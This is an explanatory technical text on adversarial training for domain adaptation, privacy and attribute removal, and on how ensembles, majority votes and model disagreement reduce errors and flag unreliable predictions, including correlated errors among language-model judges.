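In one experiment, a network trained on plain handwritten digits correctly classified only 52.3% of digits blended into colour photographs. Domain-adversarial training raised this to 76.7%, compared with 96.0% for a network trained with labels for the blended images. Adapting from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits raised accuracy from 54.9% to 73.9%. Adapting in the other direction failed, and accuracy stayed at about 25%. One possible reason is that the opponent only tests whether the two sets of features look alike overall, not whether a 3 from one source ends up near the 3s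 from the other.

The method does worse when no examples from the new source are available during training. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) collects earlier results on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where a classifier trains on three styles and is tested on the fourth. Domain-adversarial training averaged 83.7% accuracy and ordinary training 85.5%. The gap was wider on sketches, at 73.5% against 79.3%. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites a finding that well-tuned ordinary training also matches or beats prominent rival methods on several benchmarks, and *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a more recent study with a similar result. The case for domain-adversarial training is therefore much stronger when a developer can collect unlabelled examples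 from the place where the model will be used.

### Hiding who was in the training data

A membership inference attack guesses whether a particular record was in a model's training set. If a hospital trained the model, a correct guess reveals that someone was a patient there. The attack works because models tend to be more confident on records they have trained on.

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, made this attack the opponent. It sees the classifier's predicted probabilities and the true label. In each round, the program trains the opponent to distinguish training records from a separate reference set, then updates the classifier to predict well and mislead the opponent. On shopping records divided into 100 types of customer, they obtained these results, where an attack accuracy of 50% is guessing:

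| λ | Accuracy on new records | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 80.1% | 67.6% |
| 1 | 78.3% | 57.0% |
| 3 | 76.5% | 51.8% |
| 10 | 70.1% | 50.6% |

At λ = 3, the defence appears to give almost complete privacy while lowering accuracy by 3.6 points, but the privacy figures come from an attack much like the one used in training. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, tried simpler attacks that need no neural network. These attacks compute a measure of the classifier's confidence in the correct label and guess "member" if it passes a threshold set separately for each class. They were right 59.5% of the time on the defended shopping model and 58.6% on a defended model of hospital records, compared with 51.6% and 51.0% in the original tests.

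Song and Mittal then took an undefended shopping model from an earlier point in its training, when it was about as accurate as the defended one. The best attack on it was right 59.2% of the time. Early stopping gave the same protection without an opponent or a reference set.

Newer work also supports simple measures against overfitting. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) compared several defences and found that early stopping gave the best balance between accuracy and running time. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that standard measures against overfitting, or starting from a model trained on other data, can give strong protection without reducing accuracy. That protection is measured only against particular attacks, whereas differential privacy gives a proven limit on how much any single record can affect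 the result. Private voting by teacher models is one way to achieve differential privacy. In the 2025 comparison, differential privacy made the attack barely more accurate than guessing but also lowered the model's accuracy significantly.

### What a fresh classifier can still recover

Protected information can remain in an encoder's output even when the opponent trained to recover it does no better than guessing. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, as inferred from dialect and location. By the end of training, the opponent was right 49.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the opponent, on the same data. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets that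 the encoder had never seen. When the task was instead to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, a new classifier identified race correctly 63.1% of the time.

Adversarial training still removed some of the information, since the corresponding figures without it were 64.5% for sentiment and 71.5% for mentions. Sentiment accuracy fell from 67.4% to 64.7%.

The likely explanation is that the encoder only has to defeat the current opponent. Because the features keep changing during training, the opponent may never learn to recover all the protected information in them. A new classifier trained afterward works with fixed features, so it can find what the opponent missed. Similarly, in one-step adversarial training, an image classifier can learn to resist the attack used in training but remain vulnerable to others.

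Stronger opponents helped only a little. Training against five opponents at once reduced the recovery of race in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but training against two raised it to 57.4%. With ten, the network could not learn the main task. Raising λ to 5 also left sentiment accuracy at 50%.

More recent methods for removing an attribute from a model's features do better by dropping the opposing network. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier methods, including an adversarial one, on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned for each task. Even the best earlier method left race or gender recoverable at 12 to 14 points above chance. Their own method directly minimises a measure of statistical dependence between the features and the attribute, and it reduced recovery to near chance. *Principled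 Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested another such method with three kinds of newly trained classifier. On short biographies, the classifiers recovered gender only 0.6 to 3.1 points more often than always guessing the more common gender would, and could still predict the person's profession about 75% of the time. On one set of tweets, however, the classifiers recovered race up to 7 points above chance.

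The choice of test matters as much as the choice of method. LEACE, a widely used technique, provably prevents any linear classifier from recovering the attribute from the data used to fit LEACE. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) applied it to features of celebrity photographs, and a linear test scored exactly 0.5, equivalent to guessing. Nonlinear attackers that were also given a second attribute of each face scored between 0.86 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect. LEACE had left more than 90% of this leakage in place.

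*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) likewise found that low leakage overall does not guarantee low leakage among examples with the same task label. A developer who wants equalised odds therefore needs to train fresh classifiers separately within each label, because a test on all the examples together can miss the differences that equalised odds forbids.

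## How much error averaging and voting remove

Adversarial training changes a single model so that it makes fewer errors. An ensemble instead outvotes its members' errors, and how much this helps depends on how accurate the members are and how often they are wrong on the same inputs.

### Making the members differ

Averaging identical models does not reduce error, so the members of an ensemble must differ. Bagging makes them differ by resampling the training data. Each member trains on N examples drawn at random with replacement from a training set of N, so some examples appear several times and about a third are left out.

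In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1996) tested this on decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple questions about its features. Across 11 datasets, a vote among 50 trees cut the error rate by 6% to 77%, for example from 12.6% to 6.4% on a letter-recognition dataset. Bagging only helps if the training method is unstable, meaning a small change in the data can produce a noticeably different model. Decision trees and neural networks are unstable, but nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training examples, are stable. Bagging a stable method can make it slightly worse.

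Random forests add a second source of variation. At each question, a tree may choose from only a small random group of features. This makes the individual trees less accurate but also less alike. In Breiman (2001), *Random Forests*, the individual trees had an error rate of 19.8% on the letter-recognition dataset, compared with 12.6% for the single tree in the earlier experiment. A forest of 100 such trees had an error rate of 3.5%, compared with 6.4% for bagging. The forest had twice as many trees as the bagged ensemble, which may explain a little of the difference.

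Breiman also proved that a forest's error rate settles at a limit as the number of trees grows, so extra trees waste computation but do not cause overfitting. The limit depends on the trees' accuracy and on how strongly their errors are correlated:

error rate ≤ ρ(1 − s²)/s²,

where ρ is the average correlation and s, the strength, is the average lead of the correct class over its strongest rival in the share of votes. If two-class trees are 80% accurate, s is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The bound is then 18% for ρ = 0.1 and 71% for ρ = 0.4. The second figure is useless as a prediction, and Breiman warned that the bound is probably loose, but it explains why making trees less accurate can be worthwhile if it also makes them less correlated.

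Neural networks trained on the same data, without resampling, also differ from one another, because training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order. Developers can increase the variation by giving the members different architectures. People who use commercial language models usually cannot train their own members, so they combine models from several suppliers or ask one model the same question several times.

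### What averaging guarantees

Many common losses, such as squared error, are convex, meaning that their graphs curve upwards as the prediction changes. When the loss is convex, the averaged prediction never has a higher loss than the members have on average.

Suppose the true value is 10 and three models predict 9, 12 and 15. Their squared errors are 1, 4 and 25, which average 10. The averaged prediction is 12, with a squared error of 4. The difference of 6 is exactly the spread of the predictions around their average, (9 + 0 + 9)/3. In general,

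average squared error of the members = squared error of the average + spread of the members.

The spread cannot be negative, which proves the guarantee for squared error. Members that always agree have no spread, so averaging them gains nothing. But the guarantee only compares the ensemble with its average member. In this example, the best model had a squared error of 1, so a user who knew which model was best would have done better to use it alone.

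Voting has no such guarantee, because the share of wrong answers is not a convex loss. Breiman pointed out that voting can make poor classifiers worse. For example, if five models each have a 40% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right and their errors are independent, the majority is right only 31.7% of the time.

### The variance of an average

A formula for the variance shows how much correlated errors limit the gain from averaging. Suppose an ensemble has J members, whose errors average out to zero over many inputs. Each member's error has variance σ², and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum contains J terms of σ² from the individual members and J(J − 1) terms of ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by J² gives the variance of the average:

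σ² × [1/J + ((J − 1)/J) × ρ].

The first term shrinks as members are added, but the second approaches ρ. An ensemble of n independent members would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives

effective number of votes = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ),

which can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Members | Variance left, ρ = 0 | Variance left, ρ = 0.4 | Effective votes, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
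| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 1.43 |
| 5 | 20% | 52% | 1.92 |
| 10 | 10% | 46% | 2.17 |
| 100 | 1% | 40.6% | 2.46 |

With ρ = 0.4, the average of five members has 52% of one member's error variance, and adding more members can't bring it below 40%. Even weak correlation matters in a large ensemble. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand members with a correlation of 0.1, which are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

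The formula also assumes that the members have no shared bias. If every member's estimate is 3 too high, the average is also 3 too high. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a large shared bias when 15 models made rough numerical estimates. One model's repeated answers to a question scattered almost independently around that model's mean, so averaging them removed the scatter. But the means were also wrong, and different models tended to be wrong in the same direction. The correlation between two models' mean errors was 0.83 on average, or about 0.65 when the analysis limited the influence of extreme questions. Averaging more answers from the same model therefore cannot remove this error, and averaging across different models removes much less of it than it would if their errors were independent.

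### Majority votes

The classic result on voting is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, the accuracy of the majority rises towards 100% as the number of voters grows. With five voters who are each 80% accurate, the majority is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 94.2%.

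Nine such voters would reach 98.0%.

When errors are correlated, the effective number of votes is not enough to predict the accuracy of a majority. For example, majority accuracy can differ between two sets of yes-or-no questions even if, on both, each member is right 80% of the time and the error correlation is 0.25.

- On half of the first set, every member is always right. On the other half, each has a 60% chance of being right.
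- On 10% of the second set, each member has only a 20% chance of being right. On the rest, each has a chance of about 87%.

If the members err independently on any given question, a very large committee gets almost everything right on the first set, because a 60% chance is still better than even. On the second set, it gets almost all of the misleading 10% wrong, so its accuracy levels off at 90%. A shared cause of error therefore limits a large committee only if it makes the members more likely to be wrong than right on some questions. Otherwise, it only raises the number of members needed.

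Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated how far voting can reduce error in a simple model of shared difficulty. Each question has a hidden difficulty that affects all members equally. Each member adds its own independent random variation, and it fails if the total crosses a threshold. In a very large committee, the random variation averages out but the difficulty remains. If members are 80% accurate and their totals have a correlation of 0.4, even an infinitely large committee with the best possible voting rule is wrong 9.2% of the time.

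### N-version programming

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the programs vote on each output. Engineers hoped that programs written independently would also fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, the programs were run on a million random inputs. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent.

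In a preliminary analysis, all the shared faults involved programs from both universities. For instance, three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method might be less reliable than calculations assuming independence had predicted, but not that it was useless.

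In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents, using 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. At least two of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometric. To find the smallest circle containing three points, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than necessary. Programs from different agents and in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

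Ron and colleagues evaluated all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that voting still reduced the mean number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group. Much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the single-program mean would have been 173. No group failed more than 419 times, but when two members of a group shared the circle mistake, the third could not outvote them.

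### Language models as voters

Language models share many errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

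Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree on them more often than if they chose at random. Whatever the reason models share a wrong answer, it can win a majority vote. Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company shared more errors, and that more accurate models shared more errors even across companies. Replacing every member of an ensemble with a better model may therefore improve the ensemble but reduce the benefit of voting.

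Developers often use language models as judges that grade the output of other models, and sometimes they combine several judges into a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, each judge had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel had

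9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the average judge and 71.8% for the best one. If the judges' errors had been independent apart from the difficulty of the questions, the panel would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions (5.1%), but the expected number with independent errors was fewer than one.

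Kohli found similar results on three other tasks:

| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Same task, different sentences | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| More plausible of two explanations | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two chatbot answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The comparison slightly favours the single judge, because Kohli identified the best one by looking at the correct answers. A developer would need labelled examples to find that judge, but would also need them to tell whether the panel was accurate.

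Ambiguity in the sentence pairs explains only part of the correlation. Many pairs were ambiguous enough that a judge could reasonably disagree with most people, but on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would have provided about 5.8 effective votes on the same task, although this estimate treats all the people as interchangeable.

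None of the obvious remedies worked well. Rewording the instructions and making the judges' answers more random had almost no effect, and asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.456. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93. The most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges helped little, and the best stable method of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one.

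Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time and split verdicts 63.1%, so disagreement among the judges can be a sign that a verdict is less reliable.

### The co-failure ceiling

Some errors are beyond the reach of any voting rule. If every member is wrong on a question, a system that picks one of their answers must be wrong too. With β for the co-failure rate, the share of inputs on which every member is wrong,

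ensemble accuracy ≤ 1 − β.

This limit also applies to a router, a program that sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. It does not apply to systems that can produce a new answer from several wrong ones, such as those that average numerical estimates.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the co-failure rate of 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with open-ended answers. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 problems, a rate of 5.2%, so no method of choosing among their answers could be right on more than 94.8% of these problems. With only 17 failures, the true rate could plausibly be between 3.0% and 8.1%. Any mistakes in the answer key would also count as failures by every model. The rate is for ordinary questions, and an attacker who searched for shared weaknesses could raise it.

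The best single model solved 83.6% of the problems, so a perfect router could gain 11.2 points. Real routers gain far less. Chen tested four routers on a separate mixture of questions with a pool of 15 models. The best router achieved 9% of the possible gain, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the other three did no better than always using the best model. The questions seem to contain little information about which model will answer them correctly.

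Pairwise correlation cannot reveal the co-failure rate, because it describes only two models at a time. Consider two pools of three models, A, B and C, that each answer four questions:

| Question | Wrong models in the first pool | Wrong models in the second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both pools, every model gets two questions wrong, every pair is wrong together on exactly one, and the error correlation between any two models is zero. But the co-failure rate is 25% in the first pool and zero in the second, so the ceilings are 75% and 100%.

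The same problem appears in real data. Chen fitted a version of the hidden-difficulty model to every pairwise correlation among the 67 models. The fitted model predicted a co-failure rate of 2.3%, less than half the observed 5.2%. A simpler version matched the data for pools of two, but its error grew steadily with pool size. Every model apparently fails on a few of the same problems, and pairwise correlations give those problems too little weight. To find the ceiling, a developer therefore has to count joint failures directly on questions with known answers.

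Question format also affects how often all the models fail together. On each of the 130 multiple-choice questions that Chen examined from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models chose the right option. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, every model failed on ten of them, a co-failure rate of 12.7%. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to guess correctly, so a very low co-failure rate on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that at least one model can answer each question without guessing.

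A majority vote can often be wrong even when at least one voter is almost always right. At least one of the nine judges was right on 94.9% of the 1,000 sentence pairs that Kohli used, but the majority was right on only 72.0%.

### Choosing members

Turkmen and colleagues proved that if models' errors were independent, the best ensemble of a given size would contain the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a slightly less accurate model may contribute more if it fails on different questions from the others. But diversity is rarely worth a large loss of accuracy. When Chen formed every group of three from 15 models of unequal quality, a majority vote was on average less accurate than the group's best member, by 10 points on hard questions and 2 points on easier ones.

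A formula from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separates the two effects. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models each have a 20% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while reducing both error rates to 15% instead lowers it to 6.8%.

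Gorbett and colleagues measured a similar reduction in correlation when they paired models from different families instead of the same family. They used simple classifiers that read the models' internal values to judge whether claims were true. With one type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The fact that a second model comes from a different supplier is therefore weak evidence that it will catch the first one's errors.

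Diversity helps when the candidates are about equally accurate. Chen compared answers from three different models of similar quality with three answers from the single best model. The different models scored 2.7 points higher on average, though the advantage ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points depending on how Chen split the samples. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more strongly correlated, the advantage fell to 2.0 points and was no longer statistically significant.

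In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou reported a way to choose diverse ensemble members without labelled questions. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program compressed two models' responses together. Responses with similar structure compress better together than separately. They then subtracted the part of the result due only to the responses' length and the characters in them.

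Tieman and Markou selected the 200 most diverse groups by this measure from all 501,942 possible groups of five models and compared them with equally capable groups on ten benchmarks. Under majority vote, the diverse groups were wrong on 11.4 of every 100 questions and correct on 72.4, while the other groups were wrong on 12.7 and correct on 71.6. No answer had a majority on the remaining questions.

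Removing about one in ten wrong answers is a modest gain, but it requires no extra ensemble members or labelled questions. Tieman and Markou suggest that the gain is small partly because today's models are so similar. Choosing members whose answers differed in meaning removed fewer wrong answers than choosing them by the structure of their responses.

The benefit also depended on the voting rule. When Tieman and Markou required four of the five members to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions than the other groups but were no more accurate on those they answered.

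## Using disagreement between models to detect unreliable predictions

When two members of an ensemble give different labels to the same input, at least one of them is wrong. A majority vote discards this information and returns a single answer. A system can instead treat the disagreement as a warning and abstain, referring the case to a person or a fallback such as a slower test.

Referring cases to a person when the models disagree only helps if the models disagree more often on the cases the ensemble gets wrong. Suppose an ensemble makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and a person has time to check 200 cases. If the system picks the 200 at random, the person will find about 20 errors, and the error rate on the other 800 will still be about 10%. If the system instead picks the 200 cases with the most disagreement, and these contain 60 of the errors, the other 800 contain 40, an error rate of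 5%.

### Deep ensembles

The standard method is the deep ensemble. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave this recipe:

1. Choose a loss whose average is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities. The usual loss for classifiers has this property.
2. Start several copies of the same network from different random weights. Five is the suggested default.
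3. Train each copy on the whole training set, in a different random order. Adding one-step adversarial examples is optional.
4. Average the probabilities that the trained networks assign to each label.

Random starting weights make an ensemble's members differ because many sets of weights fit the training data about equally well. Bagging made these ensembles worse, probably because each network then saw fewer distinct examples.

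### Ambiguous inputs and disagreement

An averaged prediction can be uncertain because each member is unsure or because the members confidently contradict each other. Entropy separates the two. For a prediction that gives each label a probability p, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 for an even split between two labels. The total splits into two parts:

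H(average prediction) = average of the members' H + disagreement.

The table applies this to two members choosing between two labels.

| First member | Second member | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 bits | 0.08 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both of the first two rows, so the total entropy is the same, but the two cases call for different responses. Members that contradict each other have learned different rules from the same data, which suggests that the data did not determine the answer. An operator should refer the case to a person and collect more labelled examples like it. When every member gives the two classes equal probability, the input is probably ambiguous, like a blurred photograph. A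 person may do no better with the same photograph, so the operator should get a clearer one or run another test. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, draw the same distinction between needing more data and needing richer data. Researchers call uncertainty from ambiguous inputs aleatoric and uncertainty from limited knowledge epistemic.

### Tests on changed data

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured this error on CIFAR-10 images under 80 combinations of distortion type, such as blur or fog, and strength. The table gives the median error across these combinations and the upper quartile, the level that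 the error exceeded in a quarter of them.

| Method | Median calibration error | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 points | 28.8 points |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 4.9 points | 18.0 points |
| Dropout | 3.4 points | 17.4 points |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 3.7 points | 11.0 points |

Temperature scaling adjusts a network's confidence by a single factor chosen on held-out data. Dropout runs one network many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. Both did about as well as the ensemble on typical distortions, but the ensemble was clearly better on the harder ones. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. On a task of predicting clicks on advertisements, however, the ensemble's median calibration error was slightly higher than the single network's (10.0 versus 9.7 points).

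Newer tests also find that ensembles reduce overconfidence but do not remove it. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) tested models on the strongest distortions of CIFAR-10. A deep ensemble was right 57.5% of the time, and its calibration error was 20.6 points, compared with 32.3 for a single network. *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (2025) found that a deep ensemble had the highest accuracy on one classification task at every level of corruption, but consistently higher error than another method on a regression task.

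Disagreement can reveal a change that the members' own confidence does not reflect. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained 100 networks on simulated climate data for 1850 to 1949 to forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, up to two years ahead. They then tested the networks on simulations running to 2098. The forecasts got worse during the 21st century, and disagreement rose from about 2040. But for forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the average member entropy fell slightly, meaning the members became more confident as they became less accurate. Disagreement rose much less in a second ensemble trained on simulations of the whole period, as expected if disagreement measures missing knowledge.

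Averaging can also make predictions underconfident. The individual El Niño networks were well calibrated on familiar data, but averaging them made short-range forecasts more accurate without raising their confidence to match. Temperature scaling the averaged forecasts corrected this.

Disagreement between models seems to be more reliable for ranking cases by risk than for measuring how large the risk is. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tested ensembles that predict a range for an engineering quantity instead of a single value. On data very different from the training data, the ranges were generally wider where the errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across datasets. But only 60% of the ranges contained the true value, so they were too narrow. An operator who can review a fixed number of cases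 needs only the ranking. Reviewing only cases whose disagreement exceeds a threshold set on familiar data is riskier, because many more errors may go unreviewed once the data change.

A method that guarantees accurate ranges on changed data can leave very few cases answered. The same benchmark included weighted conformal prediction, which sets the width of each range from errors on held-out cases, giving more weight to cases that resemble the new data. Its ranges contained the true value about as often as intended, but on the most changed data it gave no answer for 85% of cases on average. On one small dataset it gave no answer for 31% of cases even when the data had not changed.

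Adding more uncertainty to each ensemble member does not reliably help. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) replaced each member's single set of weights with a range of plausible weights around it. They tested ensembles of up to 20 members and found that, with enough members, ordinary deep ensembles did better on familiar data. The modified ensembles did slightly better on unfamiliar data, but this often came with worse results on familiar data.

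### Can one larger network do the same?

An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as one of them. A developer could instead spend that computation on a single larger network. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) argues that the larger network gives the same benefits.

Abe and colleagues start from a split like the one for entropy, but use variance to measure disagreement. They tested ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but each member was also less certain on those images. When they compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, disagreement was almost the same. In these tests, disagreement therefore added little information beyond the members' own uncertainty.

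They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network. The two had nearly identical squared errors in their predicted probabilities, both on CIFAR-10 and on a newly collected set of similar images. Combining networks and widening one network mostly helped on the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one. Across many models, accuracy on ordinary images closely predicted accuracy on changed ones, and ensembles followed the same trend as single networks, even when they mixed different architectures.

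Ovadia and colleagues had reached a different conclusion when they doubled the number of filters in a single network and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or strong distortion. The results may be compatible, because doubling the filters gives a network roughly four times as many weights, while the ensemble had ten times as many. Abe and colleagues matched the ensemble with a larger network of a different design, but acknowledge that such a network is not always easy to find. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) found that splitting one network into several independent, thinner ones improved performance when the total memory was large enough.

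There is also a theoretical case for the larger network. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied simple models that apply fixed random transformations to the input and train only the final layer. They proved that if each member has more than enough capacity to fit its training data, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance among the members therefore measures how much the prediction would change with extra capacity, not how uncertain the prediction is. Ordinary neural networks also train their earlier layers, so the proof does not cover them.

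Disagreement may even disappear as models grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that it shrank in wider networks of several designs, including modern image classifiers. Kirsch suggests this happens because a large network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones. If each member of an ensemble averaged 100 independent sub-networks, the variance between members would be a hundredth of the variance between sub-networks. Two large networks could then agree closely on an input even when their sub-networks disagree. Kirsch recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting a large network into varied sub-networks.

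The El Niño results are the strongest challenge to Abe and colleagues' conclusions, because disagreement between the ensemble's members rose while their own uncertainty fell. The difference may come from the task. Most photographs have one clear label, so a network is usually uncertain only when it lacks knowledge, and the two measures rise together. Long-range weather patterns are partly random, so a network can be uncertain for other reasons. McAfee and Barnes found that the two measures were moderately correlated for short-range forecasts, but that the correlation disappeared and then reversed as the range increased. They did not test a larger single network, though, so their study does not show that an ensemble would have forecast better than a larger network.

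A good larger network is therefore a reasonable alternative to an ensemble for accuracy and calibration on images. The case for an ensemble is stronger when outcomes are partly random and an operator needs to know whether an input is unlike the model's training data.

### Cheaper substitutes

Several methods are meant to produce useful disagreement without training and running several full networks. BatchEnsemble stores one shared table of weights for each layer and gives each member two short lists of multipliers, one for the rows and one for the columns. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four BatchEnsemble members use 1,008,000 values, compared with four million for four separate networks.

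In January 2026, Zamyatin and colleagues reported that this saving removed most of the benefit. They trained the same type of network with each method. The detection score in the table is the chance that the model is more uncertain about an image of a house number, which is unlike anything in its training data, than about a familiar CIFAR-10 image.

| Method | Calibration error, familiar images | Calibration error, strongest distortions | Detection score | Disagreement, strongest distortions |
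|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 3.4 points | 32.3 points | 0.893 | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 3.2 points | 30.8 points | 0.888 | 0.008 |
| Dropout | 2.1 points | 25.1 points | 0.884 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.7 points | 20.6 points | 0.924 | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble behaved almost like a single network. In a separate test on handwritten digits, its members had nearly identical weights and almost never disagreed, even on unfamiliar images. One reason may be that the members differ only in how they scale the rows and columns of a shared table of weights, which allows only a tiny fraction of the differences possible between separately trained networks.

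This may not hold in every setting. Zamyatin and colleagues used smaller networks and shorter training than the original BatchEnsemble paper, which reported better results. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) tested the method on tabular data instead of images. On a changed version of the Adult census data, BatchEnsemble beat a deep ensemble on every measure of uncertainty. Before relying on BatchEnsemble, a developer should therefore measure how often its members disagree on unfamiliar inputs, because if they almost never do, their agreement is little evidence that a prediction is reliable.

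Another option is to train many final layers on top of one shared network. These tend to learn the same function because they all receive the same internal signals. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis, Spadon and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty for correlated signals within these members. On a small image classifier, this raised the variance between their predictions to 42% of that in a deep ensemble of ten, compared with 0.2% for an earlier method that only forced the final layers' weights apart. Calibration error fell from 13.5 to 9.0 points, nearly halfway to the deep ensemble's 3.5, while the shared part of the network ran only once.

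Some methods need only one trained model. One in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) scored 0.885 at detecting images of house numbers, where 1 is perfect. The best method with a five-member ensemble scored 0.943, and increasing it to ten members raised the score only to 0.953. Another five-member method scored 0.843, lower than the single-model method.

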